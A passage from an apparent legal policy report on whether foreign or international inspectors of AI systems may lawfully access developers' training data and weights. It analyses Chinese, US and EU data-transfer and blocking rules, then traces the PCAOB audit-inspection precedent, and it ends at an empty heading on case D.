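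These rules restrict data in different ways, though journalists often call them all data localization. Strict localization bars data from leaving the country. A storage duty is weaker: the company must store the data in the country but may be able to send a copy abroad. Conditional transfer lets data leave once the company has met certain conditions, such as passing a government review or signing a contract with the recipient.

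Chinese law mostly requires some companies to store data in China but lets them send it abroad under certain conditions. Under Article 40 of the Personal Information Protection Law (translated by Creemers and Webster, 2021), companies that handle a great deal of personal information must store it in China, as must operators of "critical information infrastructure", such as essential power or banking networks. Both may still send it abroad if they pass a security assessment. Geopolitechs' *China Further Clarify Its Outbound Data flow Policy* reports, from official answers of April 2025, that the transfer rules apply only to important data and personal information. A Chinese developer could therefore send an inspector a collection of mathematics problems without going through any of the procedures below.

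### Personal, important and core data

Personal information is any recorded information related to an identified or identifiable person, including a name in a news story or a forum post under a traceable username. The law excludes anonymized information, but only if nobody can identify the person or reverse the anonymization. Deleting the names from medical anecdotes often would not meet this standard.

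Some personal information is also "sensitive", meaning that a leak could easily harm someone's dignity, safety or property. The law's examples include health, religious belief, biometric features, bank accounts and a person's movements. All personal information about children under 14 is sensitive. Web pages contain plenty of this information, often because people wrote about their own illnesses or their children.

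The State Council's *Regulation on Network Data Security Management* (2024) defines important data as data that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if someone leaked, altered or misused it. The data need not concern individuals. It may qualify because of its field or region, or its precision and scale. For example, ten million street photographs with dates and locations might show how often lorries visit an army base, though a single photograph is probably harmless.

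Core data is the most tightly controlled class. The *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2021) defines it as data concerning national security, the "lifelines of the national economy", important aspects of people's lives and major public interests. State secrets fall under a separate law. The Data Security Law requires stricter management of core data but doesn't describe it, and the State Council's regulation leaves this to separate state rules. None of the ordinary legal routes for sending data out of China mentions core data. A developer that held any would therefore be wise to treat it as barred from inspection unless the central government agreed, which makes core data the closest these laws come to strict localization.

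China's Data Security Law sets fines of up to 10 million yuan (roughly $1.4 million) for serious violations of its rules on exporting important data, and the staff responsible can be fined up to 1 million yuan. A company that breaks the core-data rules in a way that endangers national security faces a fine of at least 2 million yuan, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. A large developer could afford the corporate fines, but an employee who opens the files for an inspector may worry more about a personal fine.

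### How a company learns that its data is important

China's definition of important data is so broad that few developers could apply it to billions of documents. Chinese law addresses this partly by having ministries and regional governments draw up catalogues for their own industries and areas. Companies must identify and declare data that seems to match, and the authorities must then notify the company or publish their decision.

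Since March 2024, a company has not had to treat data as important for export purposes until one of those two things happens. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, set this rule in its *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (2024) after businesses had struggled with the vaguer earlier system. Loeb & Loeb's *China's CAC Answers Questions on Cross-Border Data Transfer* (2025) reports that regulators will not punish a company for failing to identify important data if no public standard exists and no department has notified it. Once notified, a company that wants to keep exporting the data has two months to apply for a security assessment.

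Where catalogues exist, they can be quite specific. The Beijing Municipal Government (2024) published one for the city's free-trade zone. Its section on cars covers location data around military sites and government offices, traffic volumes, and video from outside the vehicle that shows faces or number plates. The 2025 edition adds street imagery, and data from which someone could work out sensitive information "after aggregation and analysis". The second addition matters for AI because a training set aggregates a great deal of data, and a model trained on it may be good at the analysis. The 2024 catalogue also has a part on AI training data, which is a sensible place for a developer in the zone to start.

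In February 2026, eight authorities published further national guidance for carmakers on identifying important data, according to DLA Piper's *China new guidance on data transfer and identification of important data* (2026). A developer that trains self-driving systems therefore has much clearer instructions than one that trains a chatbot on the open web.

The chatbot developer is fairly well protected as long as the authorities have not identified any of its data as important, but they can end that protection with a notice. If officials learned that a foreign inspector was coming to read a training set, they could notify the developer that part of it was important data, and the developer would then need an assessment before sending that part abroad. The effect would resemble that of an American is-informed letter.

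### When looking counts as a transfer

When China's Cyberspace Administration introduced security assessments in 2022, it explained that data export includes giving overseas organizations or individuals access to data stored in China. Its later guide to filing standard contracts lists querying, retrieving, downloading and exporting as forms of such access. An inspector in Vienna who searches a training set on a Beijing server therefore receives a data export, even if they only read the results on a screen. China's data rules have no counterpart to the American view that remote use of a program is not an export of the program.

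The 2022 wording left some doubt about whether foreigners who view data inside China are receiving a transfer, because "overseas individuals" could mean people who are abroad or people who come from abroad. According to Zhou's *China's Cross-Border Data Transfer*, the Cyberspace Administration said in another set of answers, published in October 2025, that foreign staff who view data while physically in China are not receiving a transfer. The answer was about companies' employees, not outside inspectors, but its reasoning depends on where the viewer is and does not seem to depend on who they work for.

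Chinese data law has no equivalent of the American deemed-export rule. Its transfer rules apply when the data itself goes abroad. They also cover an inspector's notes taken abroad if the notes contain personal information or important data. General findings, such as "about 2% of the sample concerned chemistry", would contain neither.

### Three routes out of China

A company that wants to send protected data abroad from China has three main routes: a government security assessment, a standard contract with the recipient, or certification. The route depends on the kind of data and on how many people's information the company has sent abroad since 1 January of the current year. The thresholds for these numbers date from March 2024, and Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) still describes the same system.

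| What the company sends abroad | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Any important data | Security assessment |
| Ordinary personal information on 1 million people or more | Security assessment |
| Sensitive personal information on 10,000 people or more | Security assessment |
| Ordinary personal information on 100,000 to 1 million people | Standard contract or certification |
| Sensitive personal information on fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
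| Ordinary personal information on fewer than 100,000 people, and nothing sensitive | None of the three |

Operators of critical information infrastructure need an assessment to send any amount of personal information abroad, unless an exemption applies. No volume-based exemption covers sensitive information, so sending even one patient's file abroad requires a contract or certification.

**Security assessment.** The company first assesses the risks itself, then applies to the national Cyberspace Administration through the administration's provincial office. Under the 2022 assessment measures, reviewers consider whether the transfer is lawful and necessary, how much data it involves, how sensitive the data is, and whether the recipient can protect it. They normally have 45 working days after accepting an application, but can take longer over a difficult one. With up to 12 working days of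 preliminary checks, the process takes about 11 weeks. An approval lasts three years and is renewable, but it covers only the purpose, scope and kinds of data in the application. A developer that expected regular inspections could get one approval in advance, but it would have to predict what the inspectors would want.

Applications to send important data abroad are rare, but they can succeed. By March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration had completed 298 assessments, of which 44 involved important data, according to Loeb & Loeb. CADE's *China releases updated guidelines on data outbound security management* reports that those 44 covered 509 items of important data, and that officials let 325 of them (about 64%) leave the country. These were presumably ordinary business transfers by companies that thought they had a good case, so the figures are weak evidence of how officials would treat a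 foreign inspectorate.

The **standard contract** route is faster because the company doesn't need approval before it sends the data. The company assesses the effect on the people whose data it is sending, signs the government's model contract with the recipient, and files the papers within 10 working days after the contract takes effect. The provincial office then has 15 working days to check them. In the terms used for the four cases, the developer is free to give access but has to report it.

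The contract's terms would be awkward for an international agency. The overseas recipient agrees to answer questions from Chinese regulators, cooperate with their inspections and obey their decisions. It must let the developer audit how it handles the data, which would let the developer inspect the agency that is inspecting it. It must also tell the developer at once if its host government asks for the data. Chinese law governs the contract, and the people described in the data can sue under it in Chinese courts. The parties may add terms but may not contradict the model text. International organizations usually have immunity from national courts and regulators, so an agency could sign only by giving up part of it.

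Under **certification**, an accredited body examines how a company handles personal information and certifies the company for transfers abroad. The law has allowed this since 2021, but the detailed measures took effect only on 1 January 2026, according to CMS's *China issues Measures for the Certification of the Cross-Border Transfer*. Certification covers the same volumes of personal information as the standard contract, but it does not cover important data. It might suit a developer that expects many inspections.

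The 2024 provisions exempt some transfers from all three routes. A company can send the data it needs to book a hotel for a customer, manage its overseas staff or save someone's life in an emergency. None of these exemptions fits a safety inspection, and in October 2025 the Cyberspace Administration said it reads them narrowly, according to Arnold & Porter's *China issues clarifications cross border data transfer rules* (2025). Simplified duties began on 1 September 2026 for small companies that handle the information of fewer than 100,000 people, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. A developer that trains on the web will have handled the information of far more people than that.

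Two other exemptions are more promising. Companies in a pilot free-trade zone can send abroad any data not on the zone's published list without using any of the three routes. The provisions also exempt personal information that a company collected abroad and brought to China for processing, as long as the company adds no Chinese personal information or important data. A developer that kept its foreign web pages separate from its Chinese ones could perhaps show the foreign part to an inspector in Vienna freely. But developers usually mix their data before training, and the mixture would lose the exemption.

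### A training set that describes two million people

Suppose a Chinese developer has collected text from Chinese websites. The text contains information on two million identifiable people, including health or religious details about 40,000 of them. The developer isn't an operator of critical information infrastructure, its office is outside any free-trade zone, and it has sent no other personal information abroad this year. An inspector in Vienna asks for a copy of the text.

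The developer first checks whether any authority has notified it that its collection contains important data, or has published a list of important data that matches the collection. If not, it need only consider the personal information. Of the two million people, 1,960,000 appear only in ordinary information, which is above the limit of 1 million. The other 40,000 appear in sensitive information, which has a separate limit of 10,000. Either number alone would require a security assessment.

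Removing the sensitive passages would not change the route, because the collection would still describe far more than a million people. But the inspector may not need the whole collection. A random sample describing 90,000 people would need none of the three routes if the sensitive passages were removed. If they were left in and covered 2% of the people, as in the full collection, the sample would contain sensitive details about 1,800 people, and the developer would need a standard contract or certification.

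Sampling is legitimate if the inspector needs only the sample. The filing guide forbids companies from splitting a transfer to avoid an assessment, so the developer could not send the whole collection as 22 batches of about 90,000 people each. Splitting would not avoid the assessment anyway, because the batches would add up over the year.

A small sample also fits the principle of necessity better. SESEC's *Part 2—Q&A on China's Data Export Security Management Policies* explains that personal information may leave China only where there is a real need, which the Cyberspace Administration judges under Article 6 of the Personal Information Protection Law. The article requires a clear purpose and the smallest effect on people's rights. A search for dangerous biology could justify sending biology papers abroad, but would hardly justify sending a million restaurant reviews.

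The route solves only part of the problem, because the developer must also tell the people in the data who the recipient is, how to contact it and what it will do with their information. A developer that scraped a forum cannot notify most of the people in it the way a bank can notify its customers, because it does not have their addresses.

Consent is a similar difficulty, though perhaps a smaller one. Article 39 requires "separate consent" for transfers abroad, meaning consent to that specific transfer. But the law lets companies handle lawfully public information without consent, within reasonable limits. The government's standard contract requires separate consent only where the transfer relies on consent. A developer could therefore argue that scraped public posts need no separate consent. The argument is weaker for sensitive details, and for posts whose writers would never have expected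 foreign inspectors to read them.

The figure of two million is also unrealistically exact, because nobody can reliably count the people in a web-scale collection, where one person appears under several usernames and thousands share a name. A collection can easily pass the limits. If one page in 50,000 reveals the health of a different identifiable person, a billion pages contain sensitive information on 20,000 people. A developer of a general-purpose model should probably assume that sending its whole training set abroad needs an assessment.

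### Case D

In case D, the foreign inspector reads the training data in Beijing. Under the Cyberspace Administration's interpretation, this is not a transfer abroad, so the developer needs no security assessment, standard contract or certification, even if the data includes information about hundreds of millions of people.

Domestic rules still normally require a company that provides personal information to another organization, even a local one, to notify the people concerned and get their separate consent. The rules are less strict if the other party works on the company's behalf and under its instructions, as a payroll firm does. A private evaluator under contract might fit that description, but an inspector who decides independently what to examine does not fit it well. As with a transfer abroad, the developer could argue that information that is already public does not require consent.

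If the collection includes important data, the developer must assess the risks before providing it to anyone else, unless it is performing a legal duty. Under the State Council's regulation, the developer must consider the recipient's "integrity and compliance" and whether a contract can bind the recipient. A contract would be hard to enforce against an agency with legal immunity. The developer must also record what it provided and keep the records for at least three years. Regulators would probably see some of this information, because companies with important data file a risk assessment every year. Detailed measures for these assessments took effect on 20 August 2026, according to CMS's *China Releases Measures for Network Data Security Risk Assessment* (2026).

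So under the transfer rules alone, case D needs no permission, provided that the collection contains no core data or state secrets. The inspector should leave with findings rather than extracts. If the inspector later wants to check a passage while in Vienna, opening the database to them would be a transfer, so the developer would do better to have someone in Beijing read the passage and describe its contents. A separate rule may apply if the inspector works for a foreign authority.

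A treaty could make any of this simpler. Chinese law allows treaty provisions on sending personal information abroad to apply instead of the ordinary conditions. The State Council's regulation has no such clause for important data, so a treaty on AI inspections would have to cover it expressly.

### The US rule on bulk sensitive data

The US Justice Department's rule on sensitive personal data, in force since 8 April 2025, restricts who may access data about Americans. It doesn't require companies to store anything in the United States, and they can send the data to London or Tokyo without a licence. The department wrote it to keep hostile governments from buying data that would help them track, blackmail or spy on Americans. CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule* lists the rule's six "countries of concern": China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela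 and Cuba.

The rule also restricts access by "covered persons". eCFR's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* defines these to include companies based in a country of concern, companies at least half owned by such a country or by other covered persons, foreigners who work for any of these companies or for the government of a country of concern, and foreigners who live mainly in such a country. The Attorney General can add others by name. Citizenship of a country of concern does not by itself make someone a covered person.

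The rule applies only above certain volumes, which a company counts over the previous 12 months.

| Kind of data about Americans | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Other data on human molecular biology, such as proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face or voice prints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
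| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Certain linked identifiers, such as a name with a device number | 100,000 people |

The rule covers any amount of location data for certain government sites, and any amount of data that a seller markets as being about government staff. It still applies if the data is encrypted or names are removed, which makes it stricter than Chinese law on anonymized data. But a list of only names and e-mail addresses is exempt, because the rule does not cover contact details that are linked only to other contact details.

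For AI developers, the most important exclusion is for public information. The rule does not treat data as sensitive if anyone can lawfully get it from open websites or public records. If the two million people in the Chinese example were Americans and the developer had scraped everything from open forums, the rule would hardly apply to their data. The rule applies to material that a developer obtained privately, such as licensed hospital records or its users' chatbot conversations. If 12,000 American users had described their illnesses to a developer's chatbot, their conversations would exceed the limit for health data.

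The rule covers only four types of transaction: data brokerage (selling data, licensing access to it, or a similar commercial deal), vendor agreements, employment and investment. It bans data brokerage with covered persons and allows the other three under strict security requirements, which are meant to keep covered persons from seeing the data in readable form. Hiring a Chinese evaluation company would be a vendor agreement, so the company could run some kinds of automated analysis on a developer's data but not read the conversations. An unpaid inspection might not fall under any of the four types, but a certificate that lets the developer sell its model could count as something given in return.

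In a variant of case B, the agency's Chinese inspector visits an American developer's office and reads its training data, including medical conversations from 12,000 American users. Viewing data counts as access, even if the inspector takes no copy. But under the rule, anyone in the United States is a US person, whatever their nationality, and a US person is a covered person only if the Attorney General has named them. The visit is therefore probably lawful under this rule without a licence. Once back in Vienna, the inspector would still not be a covered person, because they would be a foreigner living in Austria and working for an international body.

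Export law, by contrast, goes by the inspector's citizenship. The answer under the data rule still depends on the facts. If a Chinese ministry had lent the inspector to the agency, the ministry might gain access to the data through them, and the rule bans attempts to evade it. The agency's other staff matter too, since an employee at a branch office in Beijing would normally be a covered person because they live in China. If the inspection involved data brokerage, the developer would have to make the agency promise by contract not to pass the data to such people, and the developer would have to report any breach it learned of.

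An exemption covers transactions that federal law or an international agreement requires or authorizes. The Department of Justice gives an open-ended list of existing agreements as examples, on subjects such as aviation, customs and public health. If the United States joined a treaty that gave the agency a right to inspect training data, the exemption would probably cover those inspections. A voluntary arrangement between the agency and a company would not qualify. The exemption for official US government business could cover a joint inspection under a federal contract. The Justice Department can also license individual transactions.

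### Transfers out of Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers transfers of personal data to any country outside the European Economic Area, which is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. A company can send data freely to a country whose protection the European Commission has found adequate, such as Britain or Japan. To send data to other countries, it normally needs safeguards, most often a standard contract approved by the Commission. It must then check whether the other country's surveillance laws would make the contract ineffective. The GDPR has no general exemption for transfers that involve only a few people's data.

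EU law treats remote viewing of data as a transfer, as Chinese law does. In May 2025 Ireland's data-protection authority fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could read European users' data remotely and the company had not shown that the data was properly protected there.

The GDPR also applies its transfer rules to international organizations, wherever they are. A French developer that gave its training data to the agency in Vienna would be making a restricted transfer, even though Austria is in the EU, and showing the data to the agency's inspector in Paris might also count as one. The GDPR's standard contract would raise much the same problem of immunity as the Chinese one. A better solution under the GDPR is a binding agreement between public bodies that protects the people whose data is transferred. A private developer would probably need a national regulator to receive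 the data first and share it with the agency under such an agreement.

### Whether weights contain personal data

Models memorize some of their training data, so their weights might count as personal data, in which case all of these rules could also restrict access to weights. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever, and it eventually printed passages from its training data, including real people's e-mail addresses and telephone numbers.

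Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model stores no personal data. It reasoned that training breaks text into fragments and turns them into mathematical relationships, and that no entry in the weights refers to a particular person. This describes most of a model's contents well, because the great majority of people in a training set leave no recoverable trace. The argument is much less convincing for passages that the model can reproduce word for word, since a compressed customer list is still personal data even though the file contains no readable names.

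The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, took a middle position in December 2024. It considers a model anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data from it, directly or through questions, using any means they are reasonably likely to use. Authorities have to judge each model separately. This seems the better approach because it depends on something an evaluator can test. The answer can also change with the kind of access. A public user has to get past the developer's filters, but an inspector with custody of the weights can fine-tune the model to reproduce its training data and spend months trying to extract it.

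The American rule leads to a similar result. The Federal Register's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) gives the example of a company that trains a chatbot on bulk health data and sells subscriptions to covered persons. The chatbot can reproduce the data when prompted. The Justice Department treats this as a prohibited sale of access, because the company knew or should have known that the chatbot could reveal the data. The example concerns the chatbot's answers rather than its weights, but handing over the weights would give the recipient at least as much access to the data.

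Chinese regulators have apparently not ruled on whether sending a model's weights abroad counts as a transfer of personal information. The definition of personal information covers information recorded "by electronic or other means", which is broad enough to include a telephone number that anyone can recover from a model. But Chinese developers have published the weights of many models for download worldwide, apparently without the Cyberspace Administration treating this as such a transfer. If it began to do so, it would make sense to compare the thresholds with the number of people whose details someone can extract from the model, rather than the number in the training set. A model trained on two million people's posts might reveal sensitive details about a few hundred of them, and sending its weights to Vienna would then require a standard contract or certification instead of a security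 assessment.

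## Chinese limits on handing data to foreign authorities

China's transfer rules mostly don't affect case D, because the inspector reads the training data in Beijing and no data goes abroad. Two other provisions depend on who receives the data, wherever the recipient is. Article 36 of the Data Security Law and Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law forbid companies to give data stored in China to a foreign court or enforcement body without the Chinese government's approval. Cooley (2022), in *Part 3* of a series on the Personal Information Protection Law, calls Article 41 a blocking statute, the term lawyers use for this kind of provision. Foreign officials who want a company's records have to ask the Chinese state for them instead of just pressuring the company.

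### What the two articles forbid

Article 36 covers much more material than the transfer rules do. The Data Security Law defines data as "any information record in electronic or other form", in Creemers and Webster's translation. This definition covers weights, source code, training logs, and even a collection of mathematics problems that the developer could otherwise send abroad freely. Jones Day's *China's new Data Security Law restricts cross-border transfers of data* (2021) points out that Article 36 also applies to foreign companies' operations in China. An American developer would therefore need Chinese approval before giving American prosecutors files it stores in Shanghai.

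The article covers only data stored on the mainland, so it does not apply to a copy already in Hong Kong or Singapore. Article 41 sets the same rule, but only for personal information.

Neither article defines "provide". Showing files to a foreign official in Beijing probably counts, since the Cyberspace Administration treats remote searches of a Chinese database as providing data. Its October 2025 answer about foreign staff in China doesn't help much, because it was about whether data had left the country, and Article 36 applies either way.

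Article 36 also applies to data that is handed over voluntarily. Global Law Office (2021), a Chinese law firm, notes that an earlier draft applied only when a foreign authority had asked for the data, and that the final version dropped this condition.

The law doesn't specify which "competent authorities" give approval, how they decide or how long they may take. It makes ministries responsible for data security in their own sectors, including industry, telecommunications and technology. The Cyberspace Administration coordinates them, and the Ministry of Justice normally handles requests from foreign courts. An AI developer would probably have to ask the Cyberspace Administration which office to approach, and it would be sensible to get the answer in writing.

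Even under a treaty, a Chinese developer would need its government's approval before giving data to a foreign inspector, though the treaty could oblige the government to approve. Article 36 requires Chinese authorities to follow treaties when they handle foreign requests, but its ban on companies handing over data without approval has no exception for treaties. Where no treaty exists, the authorities follow "the principle of equality and reciprocity", so China could ask for similar access abroad. If it asked for its inspectors to read an American developer's source code, the request would raise the American export questions in case B.

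| Penalty | Data Security Law, Article 36 | Personal Information Protection Law |
|---|---|---|
| Company, ordinary breach | 100,000 to 1 million yuan | Up to 1 million yuan, if it refuses to correct the breach |
| Company, serious breach | 1 million to 5 million yuan | Up to 50 million yuan, or 5% of the previous year's revenue |
| Responsible staff, ordinary breach | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
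| Responsible staff, serious breach | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan | 100,000 to 1 million yuan |

Regulators can also suspend a company's business or revoke its licences for a serious breach of either law. The percentage-based fine matters most to large developers. A developer with annual revenue of 10 billion yuan could be fined 500 million yuan (roughly $70 million) if the files contained personal information, as web data nearly always does, but at most 5 million yuan if they did not.

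### State secrets and foreign investigations

Chinese secrecy law applies to every foreign inspector, including private ones. The State Secrets Law covers classified information about national security and interests, in fields such as defence, diplomacy, the economy and science. Unlawfully giving such secrets to foreigners is a crime punishable by up to life imprisonment, or by death if the harm is particularly grave. The law lets organizations share secrets when cooperating with foreigners if they follow official procedures and sign a confidentiality agreement, but a developer could not arrange that by itself.

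A developer that trained a model for the Chinese armed forces would know that some of its data was secret, but one that collected text from the web might not, because a leaked document can lose its markings as people copy it from site to site. The Counter-Espionage Law adds to the uncertainty because since 2023 it has also covered unclassified documents and data "related to national security and interests", a phrase it does not define. An employee in Beijing may reasonably worry more about these laws than about Article 36, whose penalties are fines.

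Separate rules apply if an inspection becomes part of a foreign criminal investigation. A 2018 law on international assistance in criminal cases bars anyone in China from giving evidence to such an investigation without official consent. A developer with permission for a safety inspection could still need further consent if, after an accident, foreign prosecutors wanted the material the inspector had relied on.

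Article 177 of the Securities Law bars foreign securities regulators from collecting evidence in China themselves and bars companies from sending those regulators securities records without permission. This would matter if a Chinese AI company sold shares in New York and American regulators suspected it of misleading investors about its models. Chen (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, also mentions China's rules on countering overreaching foreign laws. The Commerce Ministry can use these rules to order companies not to obey a particular foreign law, which could include one requiring them to open their files to inspectors.

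### Which inspectors are "judicial or law enforcement" bodies

On a narrow reading, Articles 36 and 41 cover only foreign courts, prosecutors and police. The rest of Article 36 supports this reading because it mentions requests, treaties and reciprocity, which countries usually rely on to help each other with court cases. The Securities Law explicitly names regulators, which also suggests that legislators would have named them in Articles 36 and 41 if they had meant to include them.

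The Chinese wording supports a broad reading of the articles, under which they cover any foreign body that enforces rules, including a regulator that can only impose fines. Both articles use the word *zhifa*, which describes the work of tax officers, food inspectors and environmental officials as well as the police, whereas English speakers usually take "law enforcement" to mean only the police. Cooley's translation, "enforcement agencies", is therefore closer to the original than the "law enforcement agencies" in Prighter's *Chapter III* or the "law enforcement body" in the version in the CYRILLA archive.

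Global Law Office goes further and argues that a company needs approval even to file financial reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). That seems too broad. Chinese companies listed in New York file such reports regularly, and it is hard to believe that Chinese regulators consider all these filings unlawful. They might regard their approval of a company's foreign listing as covering its reports.

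Chinese authorities do not appear to have defined which foreign authorities these limits cover, and no Chinese court seems to have ruled on the question. The best official evidence is from 2022, when China's securities regulator insisted that the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law governed an American audit watchdog's access to Chinese files, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022). The watchdog is neither a court nor a police force, so the limits may cover other kinds of foreign authorities too. But both laws also contain rules on transferring data abroad, and the regulator may have had only those in mind.

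| Inspector | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign AI regulator | Free to inspect | Needs approval |
| Foreign government research institute | Free to inspect | Probably free, unless it works with an enforcement body |
| International agency | Free to inspect | Doubtful |
| Private evaluator | Free to inspect | Free, unless it acts for an enforcement body |

A **foreign AI regulator** is the inspector most likely to need approval. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, the European Commission can examine general-purpose models and fine their developers. A body with such powers enforces law in the ordinary Chinese sense, so a developer would be unwise to rely on the narrow reading.

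Britain's AI Security Institute fits the phrase badly because it is a government research institute with no power to demand models or punish anyone. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a harder case because it is part of the Commerce Department, which also enforces export controls. A Chinese developer might reasonably fear that whatever it showed the centre's scientists would reach the department's investigators.

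There is a fairly good argument that neither article applies to the **international agency**, because both use "foreign" to mean belonging to another state, and the agency belongs to no single country. The argument is weaker if the agency reports violations to governments that can punish the developer, or if its inspector is on loan from a foreign ministry. A treaty setting up the agency should name the Chinese authority that approves its visits, so that developers don't have to decide for themselves whether the articles apply.

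A **private evaluator** is normally outside both articles, but its legal form may not protect it. CGTN's *Chinese authorities sign agreement with U.S. on audit oversight* (2022) mentions that the American audit watchdog is a nonprofit corporation. China still dealt with it as a foreign regulator because Congress had created it to oversee audits. An evaluator that inspects for a foreign regulator, or has to hand it the files, could be treated the same way.

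### The long dispute over audit papers

The closest precedent for foreign inspections in China is the work of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The US Congress created the board in 2002 to check the work of auditors, after accounting scandals that included the collapse of the energy company Enron. The board inspects any accounting firm, in more than 50 jurisdictions, that audits a company with shares on an American exchange. Its inspectors read audit papers, which record how an auditor checked a company's accounts.

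China refused to give the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American audit regulator, the access it wanted to audit papers. In 2009 the China Securities Regulatory Commission issued rules that limited access to these papers, citing national security. WilmerHale's *PCAOB and China reach agreement on sharing information* gives national sovereignty and state secrets as the main grounds for the refusal. Meanwhile, American regulators were asking questions about the accounts of more than 100 Chinese companies.

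In 2013, China agreed to provide papers for particular investigations. That July, the Chinese securities regulator said it was preparing to hand over one company's papers, according to Ropes & Gray's *Chinese securities regulator announces plans to produce documents in ongoing Big Four* (2013). Regular inspections were harder to arrange. A trial programme began in 2016, but the American board soon decided it was not seeing enough, and the talks stalled.

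Chinese officials described these years differently. In May 2020 they told Xinhua that they had helped the board with a trial inspection of a Chinese firm in 2017 and had proposed joint inspections several times since 2019. That August they said China had "never prohibited or prevented" accounting firms from giving papers to foreign regulators (Roland, 2020, *Chinese officials say a proposal was sent to US regulators*). Both accounts could be accurate, because the Chinese wanted joint control of inspections, while the board wanted to choose what to see.

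Congress then gave the board a much stronger bargaining position. The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of December 2020 required the SEC to stop trading in companies whose auditors the board could not inspect, if a foreign government had blocked inspections for three years in a row. In 2021 the board determined that China was blocking it, which started the three-year count. About 200 Chinese companies, worth some $1.3 trillion, stood to lose their American listings. Congress shortened the period to two years in December 2022.

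In May 2022 the SEC official YJ Fischer suggested that companies too sensitive to inspect could voluntarily delist from US exchanges so that the rest could stay, according to a summary by the lawyer Li Shoushuang. That August five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange.

### The agreement of August 2022

On 26 August 2022 the board signed an agreement, the Statement of Protocol, with the Chinese securities regulator and finance ministry. PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) presents it as the most detailed agreement the board had reached with China. The board could choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting Chinese officials, read complete audit papers and keep what it needed, and question everyone involved in an audit. It could also pass its findings to the SEC for use in enforcement cases, according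 to Winston & Strawn's *Updates on audit oversight cooperation between US PCAOB and Chinese authorities*.

Neither side published the text of the arrangement, reportedly at China's request, and their descriptions of it differed. Chinese officials stressed that it was reciprocal and that Chinese law would still govern the data. The law firm Han Kun (2022) summarizes their position as a duty to help the other side fully, within what the law allows. Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* quotes the American side as saying that nothing could be withheld or redacted "for any reason".

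Two arrangements made these positions easier to reconcile. Inspectors would see some restricted data, such as personal details, only in a "view only" setting. The papers would reach the board through Chinese regulators, who would also take part in interviews, according to Jones Day's *US and Chinese regulators sign agreement on access to audit materials* (2022). This second arrangement also addresses the Article 36 problem, because the accounting firm gives its papers to a Chinese authority, which decides to pass them on.

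China's 2009 rules required Chinese regulators to lead on-site inspections. A 2022 draft dropped that requirement, and the revised rules took effect in March 2023.

### The first inspections

The PCAOB sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks between September and November 2022. Accounting Today's *PCAOB gives China a passing grade on inspection access* reported that the team was more than twice the usual size and stayed three weeks longer than normal. The team inspected KPMG Huazhen from the mainland and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. The South China Morning Post reported that China had never before let audit records leave the mainland for inspection.

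The inspectors tested whether they could freely choose which audits to inspect. They began with five, then added one at each firm after learning more about its work, and another after a firm disclosed new information on the first day. They deliberately chose kinds of audit that China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned companies. They read thousands of pages, and Chinese officials sent the requested documents in two batches, halfway through and at the end. Separate investigators finished taking testimony on 11 November. The PCAOB reported in its December account of the visit that Chinese authorities withheld and redacted nothing.

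On 15 December the board voted to withdraw its finding that China was blocking inspections. Its chair, Erica Williams, said the access was "only possible because of the leverage" Congress had created (PCAOB, 2022). She also warned against reading the vote as "a clean bill of health" for the firms.

Caixin Global's *US audit watchdog finds deficiencies in first China inspection* (2023) reports that the results, published in May 2023, showed serious shortcomings in all four of KPMG Huazhen's audits and three of PricewaterhouseCoopers' four. This is decent evidence that the access was real, since a staged inspection would be unlikely to find so many problems. It doesn't prove that the inspectors saw everything, because they could not easily tell if a document had never been put in the file.

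### From Hong Kong to Shanghai

A second team went to Hong Kong in June 2023 to inspect audits of about a dozen companies, including Didi and NetEase, according to the Taipei Times (2023). In PCAOB's *Financial Statement Auditors*, board member George Botic says that by September 2025 the inspections were in their fourth year and had produced critical findings at every firm. The board also punished some auditors. Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the board permanently barred a Hong Kong firm over audits that included those of Luckin Coffee, a Chinese café chain.

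The agreement has critics in both countries. Che and Zuo (2023), two Chinese researchers, worry that the board may take important data abroad and pass it to others. In a July 2025 letter, Senator Rick Scott (2025) and Representative John Moolenaar complained that the deal lets China control access and withhold some kinds of information. The board's account of the first inspections contradicts the American complaint, at least for 2022, but the agreement's text is still secret, so outsiders can't check what it entitles China to withhold.

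Companies may also have found a way around the inspections. Botic counted about 70 Chinese companies that had listed in the United States by that point in 2025, most of them with auditors outside China. Roland (2026) reports in *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* that SEC chair Paul Atkins told senators in February 2026 that the board's new members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement.

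Even so, inspectors now work on the mainland. In October 2026 the board's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days there, watching an inspection in Shanghai and meeting senior regulators in Beijing. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) describes this as the first mainland visit by a chair of the board.

### What the precedent means for case D

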